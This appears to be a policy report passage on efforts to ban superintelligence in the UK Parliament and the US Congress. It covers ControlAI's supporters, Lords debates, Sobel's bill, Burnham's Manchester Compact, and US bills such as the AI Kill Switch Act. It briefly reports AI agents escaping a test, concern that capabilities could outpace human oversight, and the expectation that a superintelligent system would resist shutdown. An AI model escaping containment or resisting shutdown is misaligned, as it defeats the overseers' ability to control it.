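ControlAI's *Our Campaign* reported 24 supporters in early March 2025. The total was 90 on 11 November, passed 100 in the second week of December, and reached 125 on 5 May 2026.

Journalists reported similar figures. Hersey (2025), in *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation*, covered the hundredth signature for the news service MLex, and California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reported that the total included members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In July, Ahmed put the total at more than 125. But these articles appear to rely on ControlAI's own count, so they only weakly confirm it.

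Counting the names that ControlAI publishes is a better check. In mid-May 2026 its page listed 120 different people (one MP appeared twice), made up of 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of the devolved legislatures. The other five may have been missing because the page was out of date. The devolved members can't vote on a bill at Westminster. Of these, 25 belonged to the Scottish and Welsh parliaments, which both held elections that month, so some may have lost their seats.

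| Party | MPs elected in 2024 | On ControlAI's list, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 411 | 25 |
| Conservative | 121 | 3 |
| Liberal Democrat | 72 | 1 |
| Scottish National Party | 9 | 5 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 |
| Green | 4 | 4 |
| SDLP and Alliance (Northern Ireland) | 3 | 2 |
| All others | 26 | 0 |

The campaign has supporters in most parties, including John McDonnell, from the left of Labour, and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne. But support is strongest in small parties that don't have the votes to pass a law. Only 6% of Labour's MPs signed, partly because MPs with government jobs rarely join outside campaigns.

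The peers are a more distinguished group, including Viscount Camrose, a former Conservative AI minister; Lord Browne, a former defence secretary; Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland; Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service; and two bishops. Peers have no constituents, and many have no party whip to obey, so signing something controversial is less politically risky for them than for an MP.

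### Five sessions in Parliament

The first debate in this period owed more to another campaign group, PauseAI. On 10 December 2025 the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed opened a 90-minute debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, where MPs debate topics but can't vote on them. Mohamed thanked PauseAI for its help, and people from ControlAI watched from the gallery. Most of the debate was about chatbots, deepfakes and copyright (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, a signatory, was the only speaker to call for a prohibition on superintelligence, and he said it would have to include the United States and China to be effective. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, thought it naive at best to expect hostile states to observe international rules. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that regulators should deal with most AI at the point where people use it, and declined to predict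 any legislation.

ControlAI had much more influence in the Lords. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, thanked the group for helping with his speech and called on the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent its development on British soil, and champion an international prohibition (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Other speakers used lines that García Martínez recommends for briefings. Baroness Foster said that engineers grow modern AI rather than build it piece by piece, and Lord Goldsmith quoted Dario Amodei's three-percent estimate.

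Baroness Bennett, a Green peer who has not signed the statement, thought there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI and cited experts who doubt that language models alone can reach it. A House of Lords Library briefing reported that experts agreed AI could not yet undermine human control, although some systems had rudimentary versions of the skills to do so. The break-in at Hugging Face six months later made that reassurance look somewhat weaker.

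Lord Leong, answering for the government, accepted that advanced AI had become a national security issue and said ministers were preparing for the possibility of rapid progress. He did not take up any of Fairfax's three demands. He also doubted that a single bill could cover all of AI, though Fairfax had not asked for such a bill.

On 26 January Lord Hunt raised the subject at question time. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat signatory, complained that 18 months after the manifesto the government had published neither a consultation nor a draft law, according to Westminster Brief. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, said the government did not speculate about future legislation. The Conservative peer Baroness Harding asked for an ethics commission like the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led on embryo research in the 1980s. Lloyd pointed to AISI's existing work instead.

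Hunt built on Harding's example when he opened his debate on an international moratorium three days later. Warnock's committee proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research when scientists could keep embryos alive for only about two days, and Hunt argued that settling the question early had given British research an advantage. The limit is a good precedent for legislating before a technology exists, but a superintelligence ban has no limit as easy to measure as a number of days. Warnock's rule also allowed research up to the limit, which makes it closer to licensing than to a ban.

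The moratorium divided the House more than the statement had. In the debate, as published on Parallel Parliament (2026), Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, called a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term with Donald Trump in the White House. The crossbench peer Lord Tarassenko, who had talked to colleagues at AISI, thought it would be unenforceable. He preferred a commission and a consultation on giving AISI legal powers to test models. ControlAI's statement is worded broadly enough that his proposal could also satisfy it.

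Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, feared that a one-sided moratorium would hold back the West while North Korea or al-Qaeda developed superintelligence, because AI takes fewer resources than nuclear weapons and is easier to hide. This objection applies better to Fairfax's ban on British soil than to Hunt's proposal for an international agreement. Markham also underestimated how hard large data centres are to hide, at least until training takes much less computing power.

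Lloyd did not say whether the government would support a moratorium. She said the government was prepared to take further action on AI, but also that Britain would be safest if it led in developing and using the technology. A minister who believes that has a security reason to reject a ban as well as an economic one.

Berger asked the last of these questions on 3 February. Leong told her that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security. Berger overstated his answer, taking it to mean that superintelligence was expected within a couple of years, and the Conservative Lord Ranger replied that most experts expected it between 2040 and 2045, if at all. Leong promised to "legislate where necessary" (Parallel Parliament, 2026) but gave no timetable. No minister in the five sessions described superintelligence as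 an extinction risk or agreed to prohibit it.

### How much the campaign changed

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds it among the fastest at gathering signatures. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians, while ControlAI won 125 in 16 months. But much of that difference comes from peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Zero Hour's total included 192 MPs, or about three a month, which is roughly the rate at which ControlAI recruited MPs. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, won the support of 87 MPs in a year.

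ControlAI started from a harder position than Zero Hour, since few politicians had heard of superintelligence, while Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour began. ControlAI also had much less access to ministers than AI companies did. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry or its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is somewhat unfair, as lgonza concedes, because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers. Still, most of the people it persuaded do not decide government policy.

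The campaign's clearest achievement is that some signatories later proposed laws. In March 2026 Sobel, with ControlAI's help, tabled the data-centre kill switch as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Eleven MPs from three parties, including McDonnell and Swayne, co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. In September Sobel introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, and Pinsent Masons credits that bill to ControlAI.

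By then some supporters were willing to go beyond the statement's call for regulation and ask for a ban. Stan lists McDonnell, Goldsmith, Foster and Butler among the 70-odd MPs and peers who backed September's letter to the prime minister. About 90 members of the two Houses had signed the statement by May. The two groups may not overlap completely, but ControlAI seems to have kept much of its support when it began asking for a ban.

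## Whether the United Kingdom could pass a ban

A British government that wanted to ban superintelligence could do so within weeks, but seventy sympathetic MPs and peers can achieve very little without the government's support. The governing party normally has a majority in the House of Commons, controls most of the Commons timetable, and tells its MPs how to vote. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in 2024. The House of Lords can amend bills and delay most of them by about a year, but it can't permanently block a bill that the Commons insists on.

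Parliament has already rushed through a ban on something nobody had yet done. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that Britain's law on embryo research did not cover cloned embryos. Less than three weeks later, the Human Reproductive Cloning Act became law, making it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Parliament moved even faster in April 2025, when both Houses passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act on a single Saturday so that the business secretary could keep the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe running. The cloning law is the closer precedent for a superintelligence ban, but it was much easier to write because it forbade one physical act in a clinic. It also did not threaten the profits of any large industry.

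Without that urgency, government bills move slowly too. In November 2025, ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for services such as energy and water (SCL, *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament*, 2025). A year later it was still not law.

### Sobel's bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, Stan reports. The rule lets a backbencher (an MP with no government job) speak for up to ten minutes in favour of a new law. One opponent may reply, and if the House agrees, the MP can bring in the bill. MPs often agree because it commits them to nothing. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that members often propose such bills to raise awareness. Sobel accepted in PoliticsHome that the bill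 might not bring about an international agreement on its own, but said it would force the government to face the threat.

The letter to Burnham followed on 11 September. Its signatories included 15 former ministers, according to Stan. They asked him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States and China, to build a "coalition of the willing" and pursue a global agreement.

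By then the government had refused to back the bill. On the day Sobel introduced it, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were leaving room for narrower measures on national security risks. Ministers kept to that approach for the rest of the autumn.

The bill's second reading, the first full debate on any bill, was scheduled for Friday 13 November, but a date doesn't guarantee a debate. The Commons sets aside 13 Fridays in a session for backbenchers' bills, and those from MPs who won places in an annual ballot generally come first. Debate stops at 2.30 p.m. If the House hasn't reached a bill by then, it can advance only if nobody objects, and a single government whip can block it by calling out "object". Pinsent Masons says such bills rarely become law because of this shortage of time.

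It is unclear whether the Commons reached Sobel's bill that day. Even in a full debate, an opponent can keep talking until time runs out, and supporters can force a vote only if at least 100 MPs vote to close the debate. Most MPs spend Fridays in their constituencies. Only 44 MPs were on ControlAI's list in May, and the statement they had signed was milder than the bill.

Some backbench bills have changed the country, but usually with the government's help. David Steel's bill to legalise abortion became the Abortion Act 1967 because Harold Wilson's ministers, while officially neutral, gave it extra time. Sobel would need Burnham to do the same. As chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Sobel has a better platform than most backbenchers, but no control over the parliamentary timetable. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published six days after Sobel introduced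 the bill, identifies gaps in legal protection both before and after companies deploy AI systems.

### From the 2024 manifesto to Burnham

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the "handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and Keir Starmer's government began drafting them after the election. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a planned bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI. In 2025 ministers put it off in favour of a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, and they introduced neither. According to Westminster Brief, when peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July 2026, the minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill", nearly the opposite of what the manifesto had suggested.

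Labour's manifesto promise to regulate frontier AI developers still has some constitutional value, because by convention the House of Lords doesn't vote down a bill that carries out a manifesto commitment. This convention would protect a law imposing safety duties on those developers, but probably not a superintelligence ban, which Labour never promised.

Burnham, who replaced Starmer in the summer of 2026, gave AI a higher place in government. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends Cabinet. An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the prime minister, as Narayan told Parliament on 12 October (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

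*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan said at Labour's autumn conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

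The legal half of the argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating it. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material may infringe copyright, but this usually leads to a civil claim by the owners. A developer with licences for all its material breaks no law. British copyright law also has little effect on training abroad. In the main British case so far, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but dropped its claim about training after accepting there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

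The practical half of Narayan's argument is stronger, since nobody is likely to assemble the largest training clusters in Britain soon. But Google DeepMind could direct training abroad from its London offices. The argument also counts in favor of a ban, because if nobody could build superintelligence in Britain, banning it there would cost the country's industry very little.

Narayan (2026) was more cautious in a letter on 23 September to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, saying the government was keeping the "full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

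### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Burnham went further on loss of control than any earlier British prime minister when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript in which he reads out the main findings of a letter AISI had sent him the day before. AISI found that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding them up. It was highly uncertain how far the process would go, but believed that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

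ControlAI had spent two years putting a similar argument to sceptical politicians, and now officials who test the models were making it. Burnham called recursive self-improvement a dangerous tipping point and said that humans must always keep control of AI. He announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

He did not propose a ban. His plan is for the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency, built on four guardrails:

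- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

A strict reading of the guardrail on control would rule out superintelligence, at least while nobody knows how to control it, but a looser reading would allow any system with a working off-switch and a developer confident of controlling it. Burnham told MPs he had borrowed the word "guardrails" from President Trump, which suggests he was choosing language Washington might accept. He also said people in the leading laboratories had told him intervention was needed. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier.

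Six days later, on 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds made the government's position on domestic law much clearer when he rejected calls for a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI on a BBC programme (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He opposed making tests before release a legal duty and said no single country could pass such a law on its own. The main reason was that Britain might lose access to the newest American models, a fear made more believable by the White House's temporary block on AISI's testing in September. Officials also worry that creating a regulator could end AISI's early access.

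Burnham wants independent experts to check developers under an international agreement, and Reynolds refuses to require such checks by national law first. These positions do not directly contradict each other, but together they leave Britain asking other countries to accept checks that it will not impose on companies itself. According to Constantin, Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had also called that week for testing before release to become normal, though that could happen without a law requiring it.

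### The clause in the cyber bill

The nearest thing to a new power over AI companies is in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel was the first to try to add a data-centre kill switch, and *Alex Sobel's amendment* covers individual AI systems as well as whole data centres. The Commons finished with the bill on 16 June without adding the clause, and Sobel asked the Lords to take it up. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers called for such a switch in September.

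Narayan said on 12 October that ministers were looking at how the bill could protect against "AI cyber and loss of control risks", for instance by having organisations report near misses. Ministers tabled their own amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

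Smith (2026) describes much broader powers in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece hostile to the clause. Smith writes that the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company or data centre uses a model, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier and bring it under the bill's rules. Smith also complains that ministers tabled the clause so late that 26 October would be the only real chance to examine it.

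Both descriptions can be accurate, because the clause mostly allows ministers to make rules later. Its effect would depend on those rules, and Reynolds's opposition to compulsory testing suggests that the first set would be mild. The clause was still not law on 30 November, when Downing Street was promising to pass the bill and planning a further amendment on whether the new rules should cover government services.

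Even on its broadest reading, the clause would work poorly as a superintelligence ban because it covers only AI that reaches essential services. A laboratory could still develop a system for its own use without supplying those services. British courts also interpret ministers' powers narrowly when ministers use them to create serious new crimes by regulation. A permanent ban with life sentences would need its own Act of Parliament.

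### What the Commons committee wants

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has seven Labour members out of eleven, has asked for much more than ministers have offered. It opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety, and then questioned current representatives of four companies. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee promised to measure the cyber bill's new protections against that evidence.

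In its report of 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps and made recommendations on each. One gap is the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Another, the absence of safety evidence before release, concerns work that a laboratory does before the public sees a product. The committee also wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm.

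Together, these powers could stop a dangerous project without a definition of superintelligence. A regulator would ask the developer for evidence that the system was safe and refuse permission if the evidence was poor. ControlAI's allies would probably regard that as too weak, because the company could keep trying until it had a convincing case. The committee admits a larger problem: American and Chinese firms develop most advanced models beyond Britain's legal reach.

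By convention the government answers a select committee within two months, so its reply is due around the middle of January 2027. Ministers would be reversing what Reynolds said in December if they promised to give AISI or another body the power to halt a model. If they refused, it would show that they were not ready even for licensing, and they would be unlikely to move to a ban on their own initiative.

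### A government bill

Only a government bill could produce an unconditional ban quickly. Burnham would need to persuade his ministers, including Reynolds, most likely in his new Cabinet committee. Getting the bill through the Commons would then be easier. The Conservative front bench and some Labour MPs might object, but the government's majority is large enough to withstand dozens of rebels.

The easiest version for the government would define ASI by outcome alone and leave out the precursors, so DeepMind could continue its work and Burnham could arrive at the G20 with the world's first ban. A law that affects nobody might also worry Washington less, although Reynolds's remarks don't suggest that ministers distinguish a narrow ban from the regulation they fear.

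A serious accident would be the most obvious trigger for a ban, but the evidence so far suggests that only certain kinds of accident would lead to one. In November hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, and Burnham said the speed of the attack pointed to AI tools. More AI-assisted attacks reached the National Cyber Security Centre that month than in the previous six months combined. The government responded with reviews and promises to strengthen cyber security, and its Budget included £500 million for work such as testing frontier AI and building cyber defences. Attacks by people using AI are a reason to improve security, while the case for a ban would come from an AI system that caused serious damage in Britain on its own and that its operators could not shut down.

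The other plausible trigger is a US restriction on superintelligence. Britain could then pass its own without risking its access to American models, which would remove the business secretary's main objection, though Britain might not be first. Unless one of these triggers occurs, a government ban before the end of 2027 looks unlikely. The clearest sign of a change would be a ban in the next King's Speech, which lists the bills the government plans for the coming session.

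### An amendment to another bill

Supporters could try to attach a ban to a bill that ministers already want, but an amendment has to fall within the bill's subject. The cyber bill covers network security, which is why the kill switch amendment dealt with data centres and why a general ban on developing ASI would be hard to include. That bill is also nearly finished. The planned bill on regulation might have a wider scope, but ministers intend it to promote growth and would resist adding a ban.

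The government has no majority in the Lords and often loses votes there, but it can ask the Commons to reverse the defeats. In 2025 peers led by the film director Baroness Kidron voted repeatedly to amend a data bill to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Commons removed the change each time, and the bill became law without it. The campaigners won little more than a promise of reports on the subject, despite support from some of the country's best-known musicians. Peers who supported a ban could expect similar treatment.

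A ban would be hard to pass in the Commons. Based on the 2024 results, and excluding Sinn Féin, whose MPs don't take their seats, an amendment that every opposition MP supported would still need about 90 Labour rebels, or about 150 if the Conservatives abstained. In May, ControlAI's list included 25 Labour MPs. For comparison, the government defeated a new clause on digital sovereignty by 255 votes to 77 on the cyber bill's last day in the Commons, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

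Governments sometimes accept part of an amendment to avoid an embarrassing vote. Ministers wrote their own AI clause after Sobel and a group of peers spent months asking for one, although the summer's break-ins probably mattered more. Amendments are therefore better suited to winning emergency powers than a ban. An amendment would seriously threaten ministers if about 90 Labour MPs signed it before the vote.

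### A ban that waits for other countries

A conditional ban fits ministers' statements better than either of these routes. Reynolds argues that no country can act alone, and Burnham wants an international agreement. Parliament could pass an Act now that takes effect only after the United States, China and perhaps a few other named countries pass their own bans. Until then, the United States would have less reason to retaliate.

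British law has a precedent in the Nuclear Explosions (Prohibition and Inspections) Act 1998, which made it a crime to set off a nuclear test explosion so that Britain could carry out the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The Act left its start date to a minister, and a law like this can wait years to take effect. The treaty is still not in force, because the United States, China and several other countries whose approval it requires have never ratified it.

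The G20 is an awkward place to agree the condition because its members decide by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. A Manchester Compact would probably be a statement of principles. A British Act could cite it but could not easily use it as a trigger, since nobody could be certain when another country had complied. Byrne's committee is looking for something firmer and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

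Britain could pass the conditional Act early in its presidency, without waiting for that convention, as an offer to the others. This could make it the first country to enact a superintelligence ban, though the Act would not initially stop any project. Campaigners might think that achieves little, but the Act would settle the definition and the penalties, leaving only the start date to decide.

A British ban would become likely only if Burnham turned his principle of human control into a prohibition. The first evidence will come from the standards AISI is due to publish before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. If they limit AI systems that improve themselves without human direction, a matching British law would be a natural next step. If they cover only testing and reporting, the Compact will probably do the same, and Parliament will have no agreed rule to enact.

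## Whether the US Congress could pass a ban

A US ban would bind the companies closest to building ASI and remove the main reason British ministers give for not passing their own. But it would be much harder to pass. A British government can push a bill through in days, whereas a federal law normally needs the approval of both chambers of Congress and the president, and different parties often control them. From January 2027 Democrats will control Congress, but Donald Trump, a Republican who opposes strict regulation of AI, will still be president.

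### The route through Congress

A bill goes first to a committee in each chamber, and the chair decides whether the committee takes it up. Most bills get no further. In August, the law firm Steptoe's tracker of federal AI bills (2026) still listed a bipartisan bill against scam advertisements as "Introduced".

A bill that leaves committee needs a majority in the House of Representatives, which is 218 votes if all 435 members take part. The Senate also passes bills by majority, but it takes 60 of the 100 senators to end debate and hold a vote, so 41 can block almost anything. Budget bills need only a majority, but Senate rules exclude measures that affect the budget only incidentally, which would include a criminal ban. The president can then sign the bill or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators when everyone votes.

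Congress has already failed to pass an easier ban, on human cloning. The House voted 265 to 162 for a ban in 2001 and passed a similar bill in 2003. President George W. Bush wanted to sign one, and almost nobody in the Senate defended cloning babies. But senators disagreed about whether to also forbid cloning embryos for medical research, and neither bill passed the Senate. The United States still has no federal law against cloning a person. The equivalent in the superintelligence debate would be agreeing to ban superintelligence but disagreeing about whether to ban its precursors.

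### Sanders and Casar's bill since September

Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, and Axios described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sanders' office, he and Greg Casar quoted earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if safeguards fell behind, and presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises.

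Over the next three weeks Sanders hosted an expert briefing for his colleagues and went to a Washington conference that Steve Bannon also attended, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The two sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September. *Congress*, a petition by the environmental campaign group Food & Water Watch, lists it as H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate.

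Roll Call reports that the bill would require companies to send their plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing a system and to get its approval before releasing one to the public. The pause on training advanced models would end only once the department was running, so its length would depend on the president, who nominates the department's leaders, and the Senate, which confirms them.

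The Department of Homeland Security began work about three months after Congress created it in November 2002, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies. An AI department would inherit few people and would have to recruit specialists who earn far more at the laboratories. A president who liked the pause could prolong it by hiring slowly, while one who disliked it could fill the posts quickly and issue lenient rules.

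Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrict. ABC News quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, who thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". A safety researcher at OpenAI also endorsed the bill. Their testimony would help in a hearing but probably wouldn't change many votes by itself.

Campaigners who worry about superintelligence are divided. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. Opponents of the ban include Daniel Castro of the think tank ITIF, who called it "a profound mistake" and argued that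 more capable AI could lower costs for American families (ITIF (2026)). That argument could appeal to Democrats too, since both parties now campaign on the cost of living.

Republicans chair every committee until January, so the bill has little prospect of a hearing before then. Sanders's earlier bill on data centres went to the Senate Commerce Committee, while a separate bill in June to create a federal AI department went to the House Oversight Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9323 (119th) Legislative Design*. A bill that creates a department, new crimes and a foreign policy may have to satisfy several House committees at once. The superintelligence bill will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and recruit co-sponsors again.

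### Milder bills, and who sponsors them

Members of Congress have proposed several other measures that would slow or control advanced AI without banning superintelligence. The table compares them with the Sanders–Casar bill.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | What it would do | What would stay legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban ASI and precursors; pause advanced models | Smaller and specialised systems |
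| Data centre moratorium | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | Stop building and upgrading AI data centres | Training any model on existing chips |
| Khanna's package | Khanna (Democrat) | Temporarily ban recursive self-improvement | ASI that human researchers develop |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Require federal testing | Developing ASI, subject to testing |
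| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Let officials order a shutdown | Developing ASI |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Publish voluntary guidelines | Everything that is legal now |

Sanders introduced the data centre bill in March with no Senate cosponsors, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined him from the House. Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026) called it the first of its kind. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), covers any site used for AI at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with very dense server racks or liquid cooling. Under it, a company could still use the chips it already has to pursue superintelligence.

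In other ways the moratorium is harsher than a ban. It would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products, sharing the industry's gains with workers and setting conditions on new data centres, including local consent and union jobs. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. Because of the 60-vote rule, 41 senators could keep it in place indefinitely. The bill would also forbid exporting chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, which at first would be almost every country, including Britain.

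Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced a package of AI rules on 29 September that included a temporary ban on "recursive AI", according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). Casar has proposed a similar "skinny bill", which would apply "until we have better control on the situation", as he said on a podcast cited in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Both measures would close the route to superintelligence that worries researchers most, but a laboratory could still build one legally if its human staff did so without automated research. Passing either would make the United States a leader in restricting a precursor to superintelligence, but it would not ban superintelligence itself.

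Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a different approach a year earlier. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department and fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced system without taking part. The department would also have to give Congress options for preventing or managing superintelligence, which could include nationalisation. The bill would leave a later Congress to decide whether to ban superintelligence.

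Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

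One such emergency is a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a model carrying out a risky action its developer did not intend. With that trigger, officials would have to prove only what a system had done, not that it was superintelligent. But they could act only once something had gone wrong, and advocates of a ban expect a superintelligent system to be able to resist the kill switch.

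The mildest of the six, by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, came out on the same day as Sanders's announcement. It would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, as Common Dreams notes.

### The votes after the midterms

Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November (Miller, 2026, *Balance of power latest*). They had 47 seats in the outgoing Senate, counting Sanders and another independent who vote with them. They needed 51 for control because the Republican vice-president, JD Vance, breaks ties. The table assumes that Democrats have the smallest possible majority in each chamber and that every Democrat would vote for a ban.

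| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes, at least | Republicans needed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 218 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 218 | 72 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 51 | 16 |

A few more Democratic seats would not change the result much. With 55 senators, the Democrats would still need five Republicans to end debate and 12 to override a veto. They could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but Trump could still veto the bill.

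The assumption of a united party is generous. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which has more than 90 members in the House. If only they voted for the ban, it would be more than 100 votes short. A rough comparison for the Senate is Sanders's best-known proposal, his Medicare for All bill, which would give every American public health insurance. It had 16 co-sponsors in 2017. With the same support, a superintelligence ban would have 17 votes, including Sanders's own, 43 short of the 60 it needs. Support for a ban may grow faster, because it appeals to some people who dislike the rest of Sanders's programme, but other Democrats attacked his data centre moratorium within days.

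Republican support is harder to find. In March, House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal a Trump executive order on AI policy that targets state laws. The American Institute of Physics page *Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans’ Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards* lists 35 Democratic co-sponsors and no Republicans. Republicans had an extra reason to avoid that bill because it directly rebuked their president, but a ban that Trump opposed would put them in much the same position.

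Control of Congress still gives the Democrats powers they lacked in 2026. Their committee chairs can call the heads of the laboratories to testify, make companies hand over documents, and send a bill to the floor. A House vote would put every member on the record, but party leaders may prefer to avoid one if it would show how many Democrats oppose a ban.

### Republicans who distrust the AI companies

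Republicans Hawley, Moran and Lawler have each backed an AI bill, but none of the three bills would bar developers from pursuing ASI. The two strictest proposals in the table came from the left. Casar hoped in November that a bill against recursive self-improvement could "maybe even" win support from Republicans, which suggests that the full bill had won little from them.

Hawley is willing to ban AI products when the harm is concrete. In October 2025 he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to stop companies from offering AI companions to children. Parents had already told Congress about teenagers who harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. But no one can yet testify to harm from superintelligence.

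The proposed department is another obstacle, because many Republicans who distrust AI companies also distrust federal agencies. In 2025 Trump ordered the closure of the Department of Education. Hawley's bill avoids the problem by giving the work to the Energy Department, whose laboratories already deal with nuclear weapons. A ban written the same way would have a better chance with Republicans, but Sanders and Casar would have to give up the new department, a central part of their plan.

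Outside Congress, hostility to the companies is louder. Bannon signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and Steinhauser is a former Republican strategist. But even Steinhauser stopped short of endorsing the Sanders–Casar bill, though in an article published the day before Sanders announced it, he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal on AI between Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping. Republican voters are less enthusiastic than Democrats about slowing AI down, so a Republican who broke with Trump to support a ban would take a risk for a cause that ranks low among voters' concerns.

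### Trump's position

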